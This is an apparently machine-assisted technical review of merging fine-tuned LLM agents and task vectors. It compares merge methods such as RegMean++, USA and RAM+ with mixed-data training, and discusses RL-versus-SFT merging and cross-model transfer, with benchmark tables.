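The composite score ranks each method relative to the others in its group, so it is a poor measure of how large the differences are in practice. Methods that collapse lower the average and increase the standard deviation, which brings the scores of the good methods closer together. The scores also can't be compared between settings, because the LoRA test included only some of the methods. For example, RegMean++ got a higher composite score with LoRA than with full training, but it did slightly worse at web tasks.

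The results are clearer on the individual benchmarks for the fully trained 30B model. For each benchmark, the specialist is the agent trained for that type of task. HotpotQA is scored by exact match, and the two benchmarks below it are scored by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Specialist | Mixed data | RegMean++ | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
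| GAIA (web) | 62.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| BrowseComp (web) | 21.0 | 28.0 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (web, Chinese) | 24.0 | 34.0 | 22.0 | 29.0 |
| MMLongBench-Doc (documents) | 64.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 63.4 |
| DocBench (documents) | 81.8 | 83.3 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| HotpotQA (retrieval) | 48.0 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 18.6 |
| AmbigQA (retrieval) | 73.7 | 58.8 | 68.2 | 38.2 |
| Bamboogle (retrieval) | 71.0 | 60.2 | 65.3 | 38.8 |

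Mixed training and RegMean++ each won four benchmarks, but the mixed-training agent was much better at hard web searches, while the RegMean++ agent was better at retrieval. Their composite scores are close because these differences partly cancel out.

The mixed model is probably better than RegMean++ at web search. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers take many searches to find. Yan and colleagues tested both models on 200 of these questions and 100 from the Chinese version. The mixed model answered 90 of the 300 correctly and RegMean++ answered 61, a gap that would be unlikely if the two were equally good. On GAIA, they differ by only three questions out of 103.

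The model from mixed training also beat the web specialist on all three web benchmarks, so the document and retrieval sessions seem to have improved its web search. The RegMean++ merge scored slightly below the specialist on all three.

With the 4B model, the composite scores are only 1.7 points apart, but mixed training scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks, including by 8 points on GAIA and 10 on Bamboogle. *Multi-task Code LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect of size in models that were trained to write and summarise code but aren't agents. Merging was the best method at 7 billion weights, and mixing the data was best at 2 billion.

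LoRA was the only setting in which RegMean++ equalled or beat mixed training on every benchmark. Its lead was at most about 3 points on most of them. But mixed training was much weaker at web search with LoRA, scoring 16.0 on BrowseComp compared with 28.0 when all the weights were trained. A developer who wanted the best web agent would still train all the weights on mixed data.

### What merging preserves and what it costs

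Merging was better at preserving skills unrelated to the agents' tasks. The table shows the percentage-point change from the original model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Method | 30B: maths / code | 4B: maths / code | 30B with LoRA: maths / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on mixed data | −1.7 / −1.8 | −1.9 / −11.9 | −7.9 / −12.8 |
| RegMean++ | +2.1 / +0.9 | −1.7 / −2.4 | −2.5 / −7.3 |
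| CAT Merging | +3.3 / +0.9 | +4.2 / +0.9 | +0.9 / +3.4 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so a 3-point change is one problem. The losses in programming are larger and more convincing. The specialists lost programming skill too, and with LoRA they fell 5 to 14 points below the original model. Merging seems to reverse part of this damage, probably because it weakens each agent's changes and so leaves the model closer to the original.

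CAT Merging, which removes the parts of each task vector that would disturb the other agents' internal activity, retained these skills best. It did worse on the agent tasks, with composite scores 5 to 10 points below those of RegMean++. Developers who train on mixed data can also limit forgetting by adding mathematics and programming examples to the mixture. Yan and colleagues didn't test this, so their results show a weakness of training on agent sessions alone.

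Merging saves computation when the specialists already exist, or when a developer wants to add a fourth skill without retraining on the other three. Mixed training took about 1,960 processor-hours, and most merges took fewer than 20. But someone had to train the specialists first, on the same 13,500 sessions in total, which probably took about as much computation as the mixed run.

Training one model on each skill in turn is a poor substitute for merging. When the 30B model was trained on web sessions, then documents, then retrieval, its GAIA score rose from 62.1 to 65.6 and then fell to 19.4. Its DocBench score fell from 80.8 to 31.2 in the last stage. Merging all the specialists at once avoids this problem because their training order doesn't matter.

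### Training agents so that they merge better

Developers who know in advance that agents will be merged may be able to prepare them for it. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, tried this with small Qwen3 models that solve mathematics, science and programming problems using a code interpreter, which runs the code they write.

These agents learned by on-policy distillation rather than ordinary SFT. The small model attempts a task, and a larger teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each word of the attempt. Training then moves the small model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

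Averaging two agents A and B, with task vectors τ_A and τ_B, moves agent A's weights by

θ_avg − θ_A = ½(τ_B − τ_A)

Averaging the weights of agents A and B halves A's own change and adds half of B's. The damage to A depends on how sharply the loss curves around A's weights. Near a minimum, moving one weight by δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature. Moving a weight by 0.2 raises the loss by about 0.2 if h is 10, but only 0.04 if h is 2. Averaging therefore does less damage to an agent in a flatter region.

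An existing technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for such regions. At each training step, it finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The new method, USA (update-aware sharpness-aware minimisation), focuses on the weights that matter most for the merge. It trains normally for ten steps and measures how far each weight has moved. It then tests changes up to five times larger for the weights that moved most than for the others.

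The table gives scores for the model with 1.7 billion weights. Each pair of rows shows one merged model's scores on its two subjects. The mixed-data model learned from a separate teacher for each subject, which was the strongest mixed-data method that Zhong and colleagues tried.

| Agents combined | Tested on | Specialist | Mixed data | Plain average | Average after USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
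| Maths and code | Maths | 35.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths and code | Code | 30.3 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 35.6 |
| Maths and science | Maths | 35.5 | 35.6 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Maths and science | Science | 48.4 | 48.9 | 45.4 | 53.5 |
| Science and code | Science | 48.4 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| Science and code | Code | 30.3 | 32.1 | 31.5 | 33.6 |

Plain averaging helped two of the three pairs, but merging the mathematics and science agents this way lowered performance in both subjects. Training had made changes of similar size to many of the same weights in those two agents. TIES, DARE and AdaMerging also failed on this pair. After USA, each of the three merged models beat both of the specialists it was made from.

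The evidence for this result is fairly strong. The scores are averages over five runs with standard deviations below one point, and the last two columns differ only in how the agents were trained. USA made little difference to unmerged agents, so the gain comes from merging. The 4-billion-weight models showed a similar improvement. However, ordinary sharpness-aware training produced 2.2 of the 4.0 points gained over plain averaging, so the new part of the method contributed less than half of the headline gain.

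USA also helped when the team merged more agents. They trained three more, for data analysis, finance and engineering, and merged up to five others into each of the original three. Scores began to fall after two or three additions with plain averaging, but with USA they were 1.9 to 4.3 points higher after five additions than after one.

The study leaves open whether this works for agents with different tools. All the agents used the same code interpreter, so their call formats never conflicted. The search agents in a further test also shared one search tool, and the team ran that test only once. In robot control, where small errors in movement can also ruin a task, standard merges of separately trained models had a success rate of zero in *MergeVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Changing the models' design before training made most of their layers mergeable, but each task still needed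 its own final layers.

USA roughly doubles the gradient computation in each training step. Developers have to choose it before they train the agents, so it can't help someone who wants to merge agents that others have already trained and published.

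## Do skills learned by reinforcement learning merge differently?

Skills learned by RL probably survive merging better than skills learned by SFT. Two studies that trained models both ways found that the RL models lost much less when merged. The usual explanation, that RL changes only a few weights, is less convincing, because researchers who merged similarly sparse models got opposite results. Methods designed for RL agents have beaten the standard ones, but mostly by small margins and on small tests.

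### How many weights does RL change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning (RL) changed only 5–30% of a model's weights, and that these were spread across nearly all of its weight matrices. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that RL left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) typically left 0.6–18.8% unchanged. Researchers describe updates that leave many weights unchanged as sparse.

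Much of the sparsity in RL weight updates comes from rounding. Developers usually run and publish models in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounding removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008, but one step of RL at a typical learning rate moves a weight by only about 0.000003.

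Training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up. In an RL run on a 30-billion-weight model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights in this precise copy stayed the same after an update. So RL changes nearly all the weights rather than training only a select few, but most of the changes are too small to alter the rounded values. A merge normally starts from the rounded weights, which don't include those small changes.

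Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, give two main reasons why RL makes such small changes. The model trains on its own attempts, which are already likely outputs, so each correction is small. RL also multiplies each correction by the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that task. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the model succeeds with probability p, the average size of the advantage is

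p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.18 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds. RL therefore changes the weights less and less as the model masters a task, while SFT has no such brake. (GRPO also divides the advantage by its standard deviation, which slows this decline but doesn't prevent it.)

In Ren and colleagues' mathematics models, the task vector had a length of 0.78 after RL and 6.50 after SFT. SFT on the model's own successful attempts gave a length of 2.36, so the source of the training data explains much of the difference.

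### What averaging does to an RL agent

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (ACL, July 2026) argues that averaging is a bad way to merge agents trained by RL. The team counted the weights that training had changed by more than 0.00001 in each of three public agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Agent | Weights changed | Share of these that neither other agent changed | Share expected by chance |
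|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% | 25% |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% | 44% |
| Memory (very long texts) | 54.3% | 47.5% | 52% |

The chance figures assume that each agent's changes fall on random weights. The changes in all three agents overlapped more than that, so RL doesn't seem to put different skills in different weights. Many weights changed only in the tool-use agent or only in the memory agent because training left about half of each agent's weights unchanged.

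Suppose training raises a weight by 0.03 in the tool-use agent and leaves it unchanged in the other two. Averaging gives (0.03 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.01, so the merged model gets only a third of the change. The team calls this signal dilution. To test its effect, they took the changes found in only one agent and added them to the original model. Performance improved in that agent's area and hardly changed elsewhere. When they divided the same changes by three, performance in that area dropped sharply.

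Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM) therefore treats each weight according to how many agents changed it. If no agent did, RAM keeps the original value. If one agent did, RAM applies the whole change, so a change of 0.03 stays 0.03. If two or three did, RAM averages only those agents' changes.

A second version, RAM+, also enlarges the changes that only one agent made, to compensate for what the agent loses at shared weights. Suppose the shared changes contribute S to an agent's performance and its unique changes contribute U. If averaging reduces S by a fraction r, the unique changes need a factor λ such that

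(1 − r)S + λU = S + U

λ = 1 + r(S/U)

S and U are unknown, so RAM+ replaces S/U with ρ, the number of shared changes divided by the number of unique ones. This assumes that every changed weight contributes equally. RAM+ caps ρ at 2 and sets r to 0.1.

| Agent | ρ | Factor λ | A unique change of 0.03 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 93.7/6.3 = 14.9, capped at 2 | 1.20 | 0.0360 |
| Tool use | 59.2/40.8 = 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.0344 |
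| Memory | 52.5/47.5 = 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.0333 |

The formula is less principled than it looks. If two agents' changes to a weight are unrelated, averaging halves each change, which suggests an r of about 0.5. The team instead tried five values from 0 to 0.20 and kept 0.1, which gave the best score on the tests they report. RAM also protects very little of the coding agent, whose unique changes affect only 0.2% of the model's weights (6.3% of 3.2%).

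Some standard methods already avoid dilution, including TIES, which leaves out the zeros when it averages, and task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1. The team tried coefficients up to 1 for task arithmetic, so dilution can't be the only reason it did worse than RAM. At a coefficient of 1, task arithmetic and RAM treat unique changes identically. They differ only at shared weights, where task arithmetic adds the changes and RAM averages them.

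### How much better are RAM and RAM+?

The main results average twelve tests, four for each skill. The paper also reports a larger set of results for each skill, and these are less favorable.

| Model | Twelve main tests | All coding results | All tool-use results | All memory results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in its own area | 64.43 | 50.92 | 77.74 | 78.36 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.28 | 48.54 | 72.86 | 66.89 |
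| DARE with task arithmetic | 63.33 | 49.30 | 76.50 | 73.92 |
| RAM | 64.82 | 49.64 | 77.51 | 76.08 |
| RAM+ | 66.55 | 49.04 | 77.45 | 77.57 |

On the twelve main tests, RAM+ beats the specialists by two points, and the paper presents this as a sign that the agents' skills reinforce each other. On the larger sets, each specialist is slightly better than both merged models in its own area. RAM+'s lead over RAM also shrinks, from 1.7 points to 0.3 when the three skills count equally. Both methods still lead task arithmetic by about five points, but they lead DARE by only one or two.

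Some of the twelve tests are very small. The paper highlights a tool-use test that requires several different function calls at once, on which RAM+ scored 70.83 and the tool-use specialist 58.33. Every score the paper gives for this test is a multiple of 1/24, which fits a set of 24 questions. On a set that size, RAM+ answered 17 correctly and the specialist 14. The main average weights all twelve tests equally, so those three extra correct answers raise it by about one point, half of RAM+'s lead over the specialists. Another table in the paper gives RAM+ 66.67 on the same test, or 16 correct answers.

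The tool-use tests also come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, so they say little about whether an agent can finish a long task.

The team found a similar pattern with three RL agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, for mathematics, searching and tool use. In these merges, TIES, a standard method, lowered the model's accuracy at following instructions by 11 points, while RAM lowered it by 2.5. Merging the three larger agents with RAM took 75 seconds, so a developer can try it quickly.

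### Why did another study find a "sparsity curse"?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They downloaded models that other teams had trained by RL to solve mathematics problems, and merged them in pairs. With three models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, every existing method they tried, including RAM, produced merged models that scored below the average of their two parents, for all three pairs and on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The table shows one pair.

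| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RL | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| The two RL models | 87.3 and 90.8 | 72.5 and 80.1 |
| Averaging | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 78.7 | 54.3 |
| TIES | 74.9 | 55.0 |
| RAM | 73.0 | 53.5 |
| SAR-Merging | 86.6 | 70.8 |

All the existing merging methods made the model worse than it had been before any RL. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, they also lowered MATH scores for every pair, though task arithmetic and TIES beat the parents' average on GSM8K in three cases.

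SAR-Merging is the team's own method. Where two models changed the same weight in opposite directions, it keeps the change from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight, estimating sensitivity from gradients on sample problems. It adds the changes everywhere else, then randomly drops some of the small changes that only one model made. It did much better than the other methods but usually still fell short of the parents' average.

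Wu and colleagues argue that models trained in separate RL runs learn different narrow "shortcuts" for solving the same problems, and that these don't combine. Their evidence is that the two models' weight changes are almost at right angles. But Ilharco and colleagues, and McClendon, use the same observation to explain why merging works. Random changes would also be nearly at right angles, so we can't use the observation to decide which side is right.

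Some of the scores are also suspect. One of the small models, trained to write code, solved 57.3% of the MATH problems but only 4.8% of the much easier GSM8K problems, probably because the scoring program failed to recognise many of its answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting point for all the 1.5-billion-weight RL models, scored 33.9% on MATH. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, measured 82.0% for it on a 500-problem sample from the same benchmark.

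A gap that large suggests the tests missed many correct solutions, perhaps because they cut off long responses. Some of the apparent damage from merging may therefore be a change in the length or format of answers rather than a loss of mathematical ability.

Wu and colleagues contrast their results with merges of SFT models, but the comparison isn't well matched. Averaging two SFT models with 7 billion weights each gave 71.9% on MATH, 13 points above the parents' average. But the parents scored 45.5% and 71.5%, so the merged model only roughly matched the better one. With the smaller SFT models, every merging method scored below the parents' average on MATH, as with the RL models. The team acknowledges that public SFT and RL models trained from the same base are hard to find.

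They also object that the agents in the RAM experiments had changed too many weights to be typical of RL, which is fair for the tool-use and memory agents. But one of their own RL models had changed 53% of its weights, about as many as the memory agent, and RAM still did worse than averaging on both pairs that included that model.

### What happens when the same team trains models both ways?

Ren and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training their own models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately for mathematics, coding, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking search results, once by SFT and once by RL. They then merged the models in pairs and measured how much of each model's original score the merged model lost.

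| Skill | SFT, averaging | SFT, TIES | RL, averaging | RL, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16% | 8.3% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Following instructions | 23% | 25% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Logic puzzles | 65% | 58% | 56% | 24% |
| All five skills | 22% | 19% | 17% | 7.1% |

The RL models lost less with all four merging methods the team tried. In further tests on three of the skills, the result held for two other RL algorithms and for base models with 3 and 24 billion weights.

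The comparison favours RL in one respect, because the team had already fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, coding and following instructions so that it could earn some reward during RL. Merging models that share this starting point is very unlikely to remove what they all learned there. Logic puzzles are a fairer test because this fine-tuning did not include them. RL still did better on the puzzles, but the averaged models lost more than half of their skill.

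The puzzle results also support the idea of signal dilution. Averaging two RL models, which halves the change to each model's weights, lost 56% of the puzzle score, while task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.7 lost only 29%. A developer can therefore reduce dilution by choosing a larger coefficient, without a special method for RL.

Ren and colleagues also ran a control that many merging studies omit, moving each model's weights in a random direction by as much as the merge had. This hardly affected performance after either kind of training, but moving an SFT model towards its merging partner clearly damaged it. The harm therefore came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

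Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They trained separate models for mathematics, science, logic and coding, merged all four, and also trained one model by RL on the mixed data. The table gives the average gain over the starting model, in percentage points.

| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
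| Separate RL models, each on its own subject | +9.3 | +6.5 |
| RL on mixed data | +8.9 | +5.6 |
| RL models merged by averaging | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| RL models merged by adding | +6.6 | +3.3 |
| RL models merged with TIES | +8.0 | +5.1 |
| Separate SFT models, each on its own subject | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| SFT models merged by averaging | −8.7 | −16.0 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the merged RL models retained 93–98% of the separate models' scores, compared with about 66% for SFT. These percentages overstate how much of the training survived merging, because the starting model already earned most of the score. Of the gain from training, TIES kept 86% in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one, while averaging kept 66% and 38%. The difference between RL and SFT is still very large, since the SFT merges scored lower than the starting model.

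Averaging also weakened the skill less than it shrank the weight changes behind it. Averaging four models reduces a change made by only one of them to a quarter of its size, but the smaller model kept two thirds of its gain.

When Zhu and colleagues left one subject's task vector out of the sum, the score in that subject fell by 7.1 points on average and the other scores rose by 0.6. The RL changes therefore behaved like fairly separate skills, which may help explain why Tang and colleagues could add their RL skill vector at full strength.

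Merging an RL model with an SFT model may be harder than merging two of the same kind. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) found that SFT and RL task vectors differed in size by a factor of about 30, and that this made TIES and DARE unreliable. This matters to developers who merge agents downloaded from different sources, since some will have been trained with SFT and others with RL.

### Can merging replace joint training for RL agents?

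Training one agent by RL on several skills means running several environments at once, such as a simulated shop and an operating system. Merging separately trained agents would be simpler. McClendon tested whether merging works equally well, using AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks across several simulated apps.

All the agents started from Qwen3-8B and used the same training method. One agent trained on easier tasks, one on harder tasks, and a third on both. McClendon merged the first two with TIES and RAM+, and tested every agent on 168 new tasks. Hidden checks determine whether a task is complete, and an agent can pass some of them without completing the task.

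| Model | Tasks completed | Success rate | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before RL | 11 | 6.6% | not reported |
| Trained on easier tasks | 21 | 12.5% | 37.9% |
| Trained on harder tasks | 23 | 13.7% | 52.3% |
| Trained on both | 27 | 16.1% | 53.9% |
| Merged with TIES | 24 | 14.3% | 44.6% |
| Merged with RAM+ | 26 | 15.5% | 45.9% |

The jointly trained agent completed 14 tasks that the RAM+ agent failed and failed 13 that the RAM+ agent completed. McClendon concludes that the merged and joint agents are statistically indistinguishable.

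Either RAM+ or joint training could still be better. With 14 disagreements one way and 13 the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5.5 points in favour of RAM+ to 6.7 points in favour of joint training. Joint training raised the success rate by only 9.5 points, so merging could lose most of that gain. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 700 tasks.

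The same test also failed to distinguish the joint agent from the one trained only on harder tasks. If indistinguishable agents were equally good, adding the easier tasks would have been useless too. A third of the 168 tasks were so hard that no agent completed more than one of them, so they couldn't help to distinguish the agents.

The joint agent clearly beat both merges on the share of checks passed, a more sensitive measure. McClendon warns against reading much into this because the ranking depends on the measure. The merged agents completed slightly more tasks than the harder-task agent but passed fewer checks. Each agent also comes from a single training run, and a repeat might give different results. These are good reasons not to call merging either worse or just as good, and McClendon describes the result as "not proven equivalence".

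The experiment was also a poor test of RAM+, because McClendon trained the agents with LoRA. A LoRA change is low-rank, but it usually affects every entry of a weight matrix at least slightly. As a result, about 65% of the weights that training had noticeably changed in one agent were also changed in the other. RAM+ treats such weights as shared and averages them, even though the two changes had the same sign only 51.9% of the time, about what chance would produce. RAM+ protects changes unique to one agent, but there were few of these, so it did nearly the same thing as plain averaging.

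The two agents learned a little in common. The cosine between their weight changes rose from 0.002 to about 0.10 during training, while random LoRA changes of the same shape had a cosine below 0.0001. The near-right angle between the agents' changes was therefore not just a side effect of LoRA.

### Can all three results be right?

The three studies used merging for different purposes. The RAM experiments combined agents with different skills, each weak outside its own area. The three agents averaged only 53.8 across all twelve tests, and every merging method in the main comparison except one beat that. Wu and colleagues mostly combined two models that were already good at the same subject, which makes the original models' average score much harder to beat. McClendon combined agents that had learned easier and harder versions of the same kind of task, and compared merging with joint training.

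Different skills can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also merged a mathematics model with a coding model. The parent models scored 32.9% and 36.6% on HumanEval, while the models merged with existing methods scored between 9.8% and 16.5%. Sparsity doesn't explain the conflict either. The parent models share their starting point with the smaller models that Zhu and colleagues merged successfully, and in both studies RL had noticeably changed only about 20–30% of the weights.

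The two studies still differ in training and scoring. Zhu and colleagues trained all their models in the same way, while Wu and colleagues downloaded models from several teams, and the teams' different training may have moved those models in less compatible directions. The studies also scored their models differently, as their two results for the same starting model show. Testing both sets of merged models with one scoring program would show how much of the conflict comes from scoring.

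The advantage of RL for agents is still mostly inferred from results in mathematics, code and puzzles. None of these studies trained agents by both SFT and RL on the same long tasks and then merged them.

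## How different can the source and target models be?

Adding a task vector unchanged works between models fine-tuned from the same base, and usually between neighbouring versions of a base. Between models trained from separate random initializations, it brings almost no gain and can do harm. Researchers have methods to convert a task vector for an unrelated model, but they have tested these methods mostly on image classifiers, where the converted vector usually brings less than half the gain of ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have transferred agent skills this way.

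### Models with the same base

Two models with a common base can still diverge during fine-tuning. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested such a pair in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*. Meta fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model into Llama 3.1 Instruct, which NVIDIA then trained into a reasoning model, Nemotron-Nano. The research institute AI2 separately fine-tuned the same base into Tülu 3. Horoi's team subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 Instruct from those of Nemotron-Nano and added the difference to Tülu 3.

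Tülu 3's average on six hard reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, rose from 20.7% to 62.8%. Nemotron-Nano averaged 68.5%. (The paper prints averages of 29.3%, 63.3% and 69.7%, which do not match the six scores beside them.)

The team also tried aligning Tülu 3 with Llama 3.1 Instruct first. Some changes to a transformer's weights leave its output the same. For example, doubling an attention layer's queries and halving its keys has no effect, because the layer uses only their products. The team searched such changes for the reordering, rotation and scaling that brought Tülu 3's weights closest to Llama 3.1 Instruct's. The best reordering always left every neuron in place, as expected for models with a common base. Alignment raised the average score to 64.0%, but the whole gain came from two small competition tests, and the average on the other four did not change.

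The transfer lowered Tülu 3's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.5% to 59.7%. A second kind of alignment, based on the models' internal activity, kept this score at 80.1% but cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, from 28.3% to 12.5%. A drop like the first one on IFEval could badly impair an agent that has to follow a strict call format.

### Neighbouring versions of a base model

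When a company releases a new version of its base model, developers would like to reuse the fine-tuning they did on the old one. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in both directions with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its Instruct version and added the difference to the other base model.

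| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA (science) | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base plus 3.1 difference | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
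| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

On MATH, the merged models mostly took on their donor's ability. The newer difference brought the older base to 44.7%, while the older difference brought the newer base to only 29.9%. Cao and colleagues had found the same for tool calling when they moved the older difference to the newer base. But this was an easy case, because the two base models score within two points of each other on every test.

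AI2 published Tülu 3's weights after each stage of training, so Lin and colleagues could check whether the gains from the last stage, RL, also carried over to Llama 3.0. On GSM8K, RL had raised Tülu 3's score from 84.1% to 87.9%, and including RL's changes in the weight difference raised the merged model's score from 81.1% to 85.1%. On MATH, RL had raised Tülu 3's score by one point, but including its changes lowered the merged model's score by half a point.

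Adding a weight difference also doesn't help if the target is already better than the donor. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting weight difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. This raised the target's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the donor's. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored 33.0% against the donor's 29.0%, and adding the difference lowered its score to 32.3%.

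To find out when transfer fails, the team took five snapshots from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. Snapshots 1 to 3 come from a long first stage on general web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Snapshots 4 and 5 come from a short second stage, which added material on science and mathematics, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. The team fine-tuned each snapshot on the same mathematics examples and added the resulting change in weights to each of the other four. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

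| Difference added | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 | Snapshot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From snapshot 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From snapshot 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From snapshot 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From snapshot 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From snapshot 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
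| Its own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Adding snapshot 4's difference to snapshot 5 worked better than fine-tuning snapshot 5 directly, but adding snapshot 1's difference cut snapshot 5's accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%, even though both snapshots came from the same training run. So a shared origin is not enough if the target kept training long after the source snapshot.

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close together, and that stronger targets benefit more from it. The second conclusion is less secure. The strong snapshots, 4 and 5, are only 6,000 steps apart, while the weak ones are about 300,000 steps apart, so closeness alone might explain why stronger targets benefit more.

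How well a difference transfers also seems to depend on the skill. When the team added the full instruction-tuning difference of the finished OLMo 2 to snapshot 3, its IFEval score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, not far below the donor's 75.6%. Its GSM8K score rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, while the donor scored 85.3%. Tool calling relies heavily on format, so it may transfer more like instruction following than mathematics, but the team didn't test it in this experiment.

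### Why plain addition fails between separately trained models

Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output. Each neuron receives one input and passes it on if that input is positive, and the output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values, h₁ and h₂. In model A, neuron 1 receives the first input and neuron 2 the second. Model B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match. Fine-tuning raises model A's output weight on h₁ from 2 to 3, so its task vector for the output weights is (+1, 0).

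| Model | Neuron 1 reads | Neuron 2 reads | Output formula | Output for input (1, 0) | Output for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first input | second input | 2h₁ + 5h₂ | 2 | 5 |
| A after fine-tuning | first input | second input | 3h₁ + 5h₂ | 3 | 5 |
| B | second input | first input | 5h₁ + 2h₂ | 2 | 5 |
| B plus A's task vector | second input | first input | 6h₁ + 2h₂ | 2 | 6 |
| B plus the swapped vector | second input | first input | 5h₁ + 3h₂ | 3 | 5 |

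Models A and B compute the same function but order their neurons differently, so adding A's task vector to B changes the response to the wrong input. Swapping the vector's entries to match B's order before adding it gives B exactly the fine-tuned behaviour. A layer with 1,000 neurons has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, so two separately trained models will practically never have the same order by chance.

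In experiments, plain addition between such models tends to have almost no effect. In one test with eight image tasks, it changed the target's average accuracy from 51.8% to 51.5%. It can also do damage, as in a test with two other image models where adding the vector at full strength lowered accuracy at reading house numbers by 22 points. Tuning the merge coefficient can hide such damage, because the best coefficient for a harmful vector is close to zero.

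### Reordering or rotating the task vector

The most direct remedy is to reorder the source model's neurons to match the target's. Git Re-Basin does this layer by layer, choosing the order that makes the two models' weights most similar. If the matrix P reorders a layer's neurons, the layer's weights W₁ become PW₁ and the next layer's weights W₂ become W₂Pᵀ, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Applying the same reordering to the task vector matches its entries to the corresponding weights in the target.

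Matching neurons between models is harder in transformers because their attention layers consist of separate heads, and a careless reordering mixes neurons from different heads. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called *TransFusion*, which first pairs up whole heads, using a measure that doesn't depend on the order of their neurons, and then matches the neurons within each pair. It also reorders the shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer, so that the input's values still line up with the output values they are added to.

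TransFusion needs no data, but its gains are small. On four image tasks, it raised the target model's average accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, compared with a gain of 0.4 points for Git Re-Basin. On four text-classification tasks, TransFusion gained between 2.5 and 6.5 points.

Separately trained networks may also mix the same information across neurons in different proportions, which no reordering can undo. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, therefore rotate each layer's weight change ΔW:

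ΔW_target = UᵀΔW_source U

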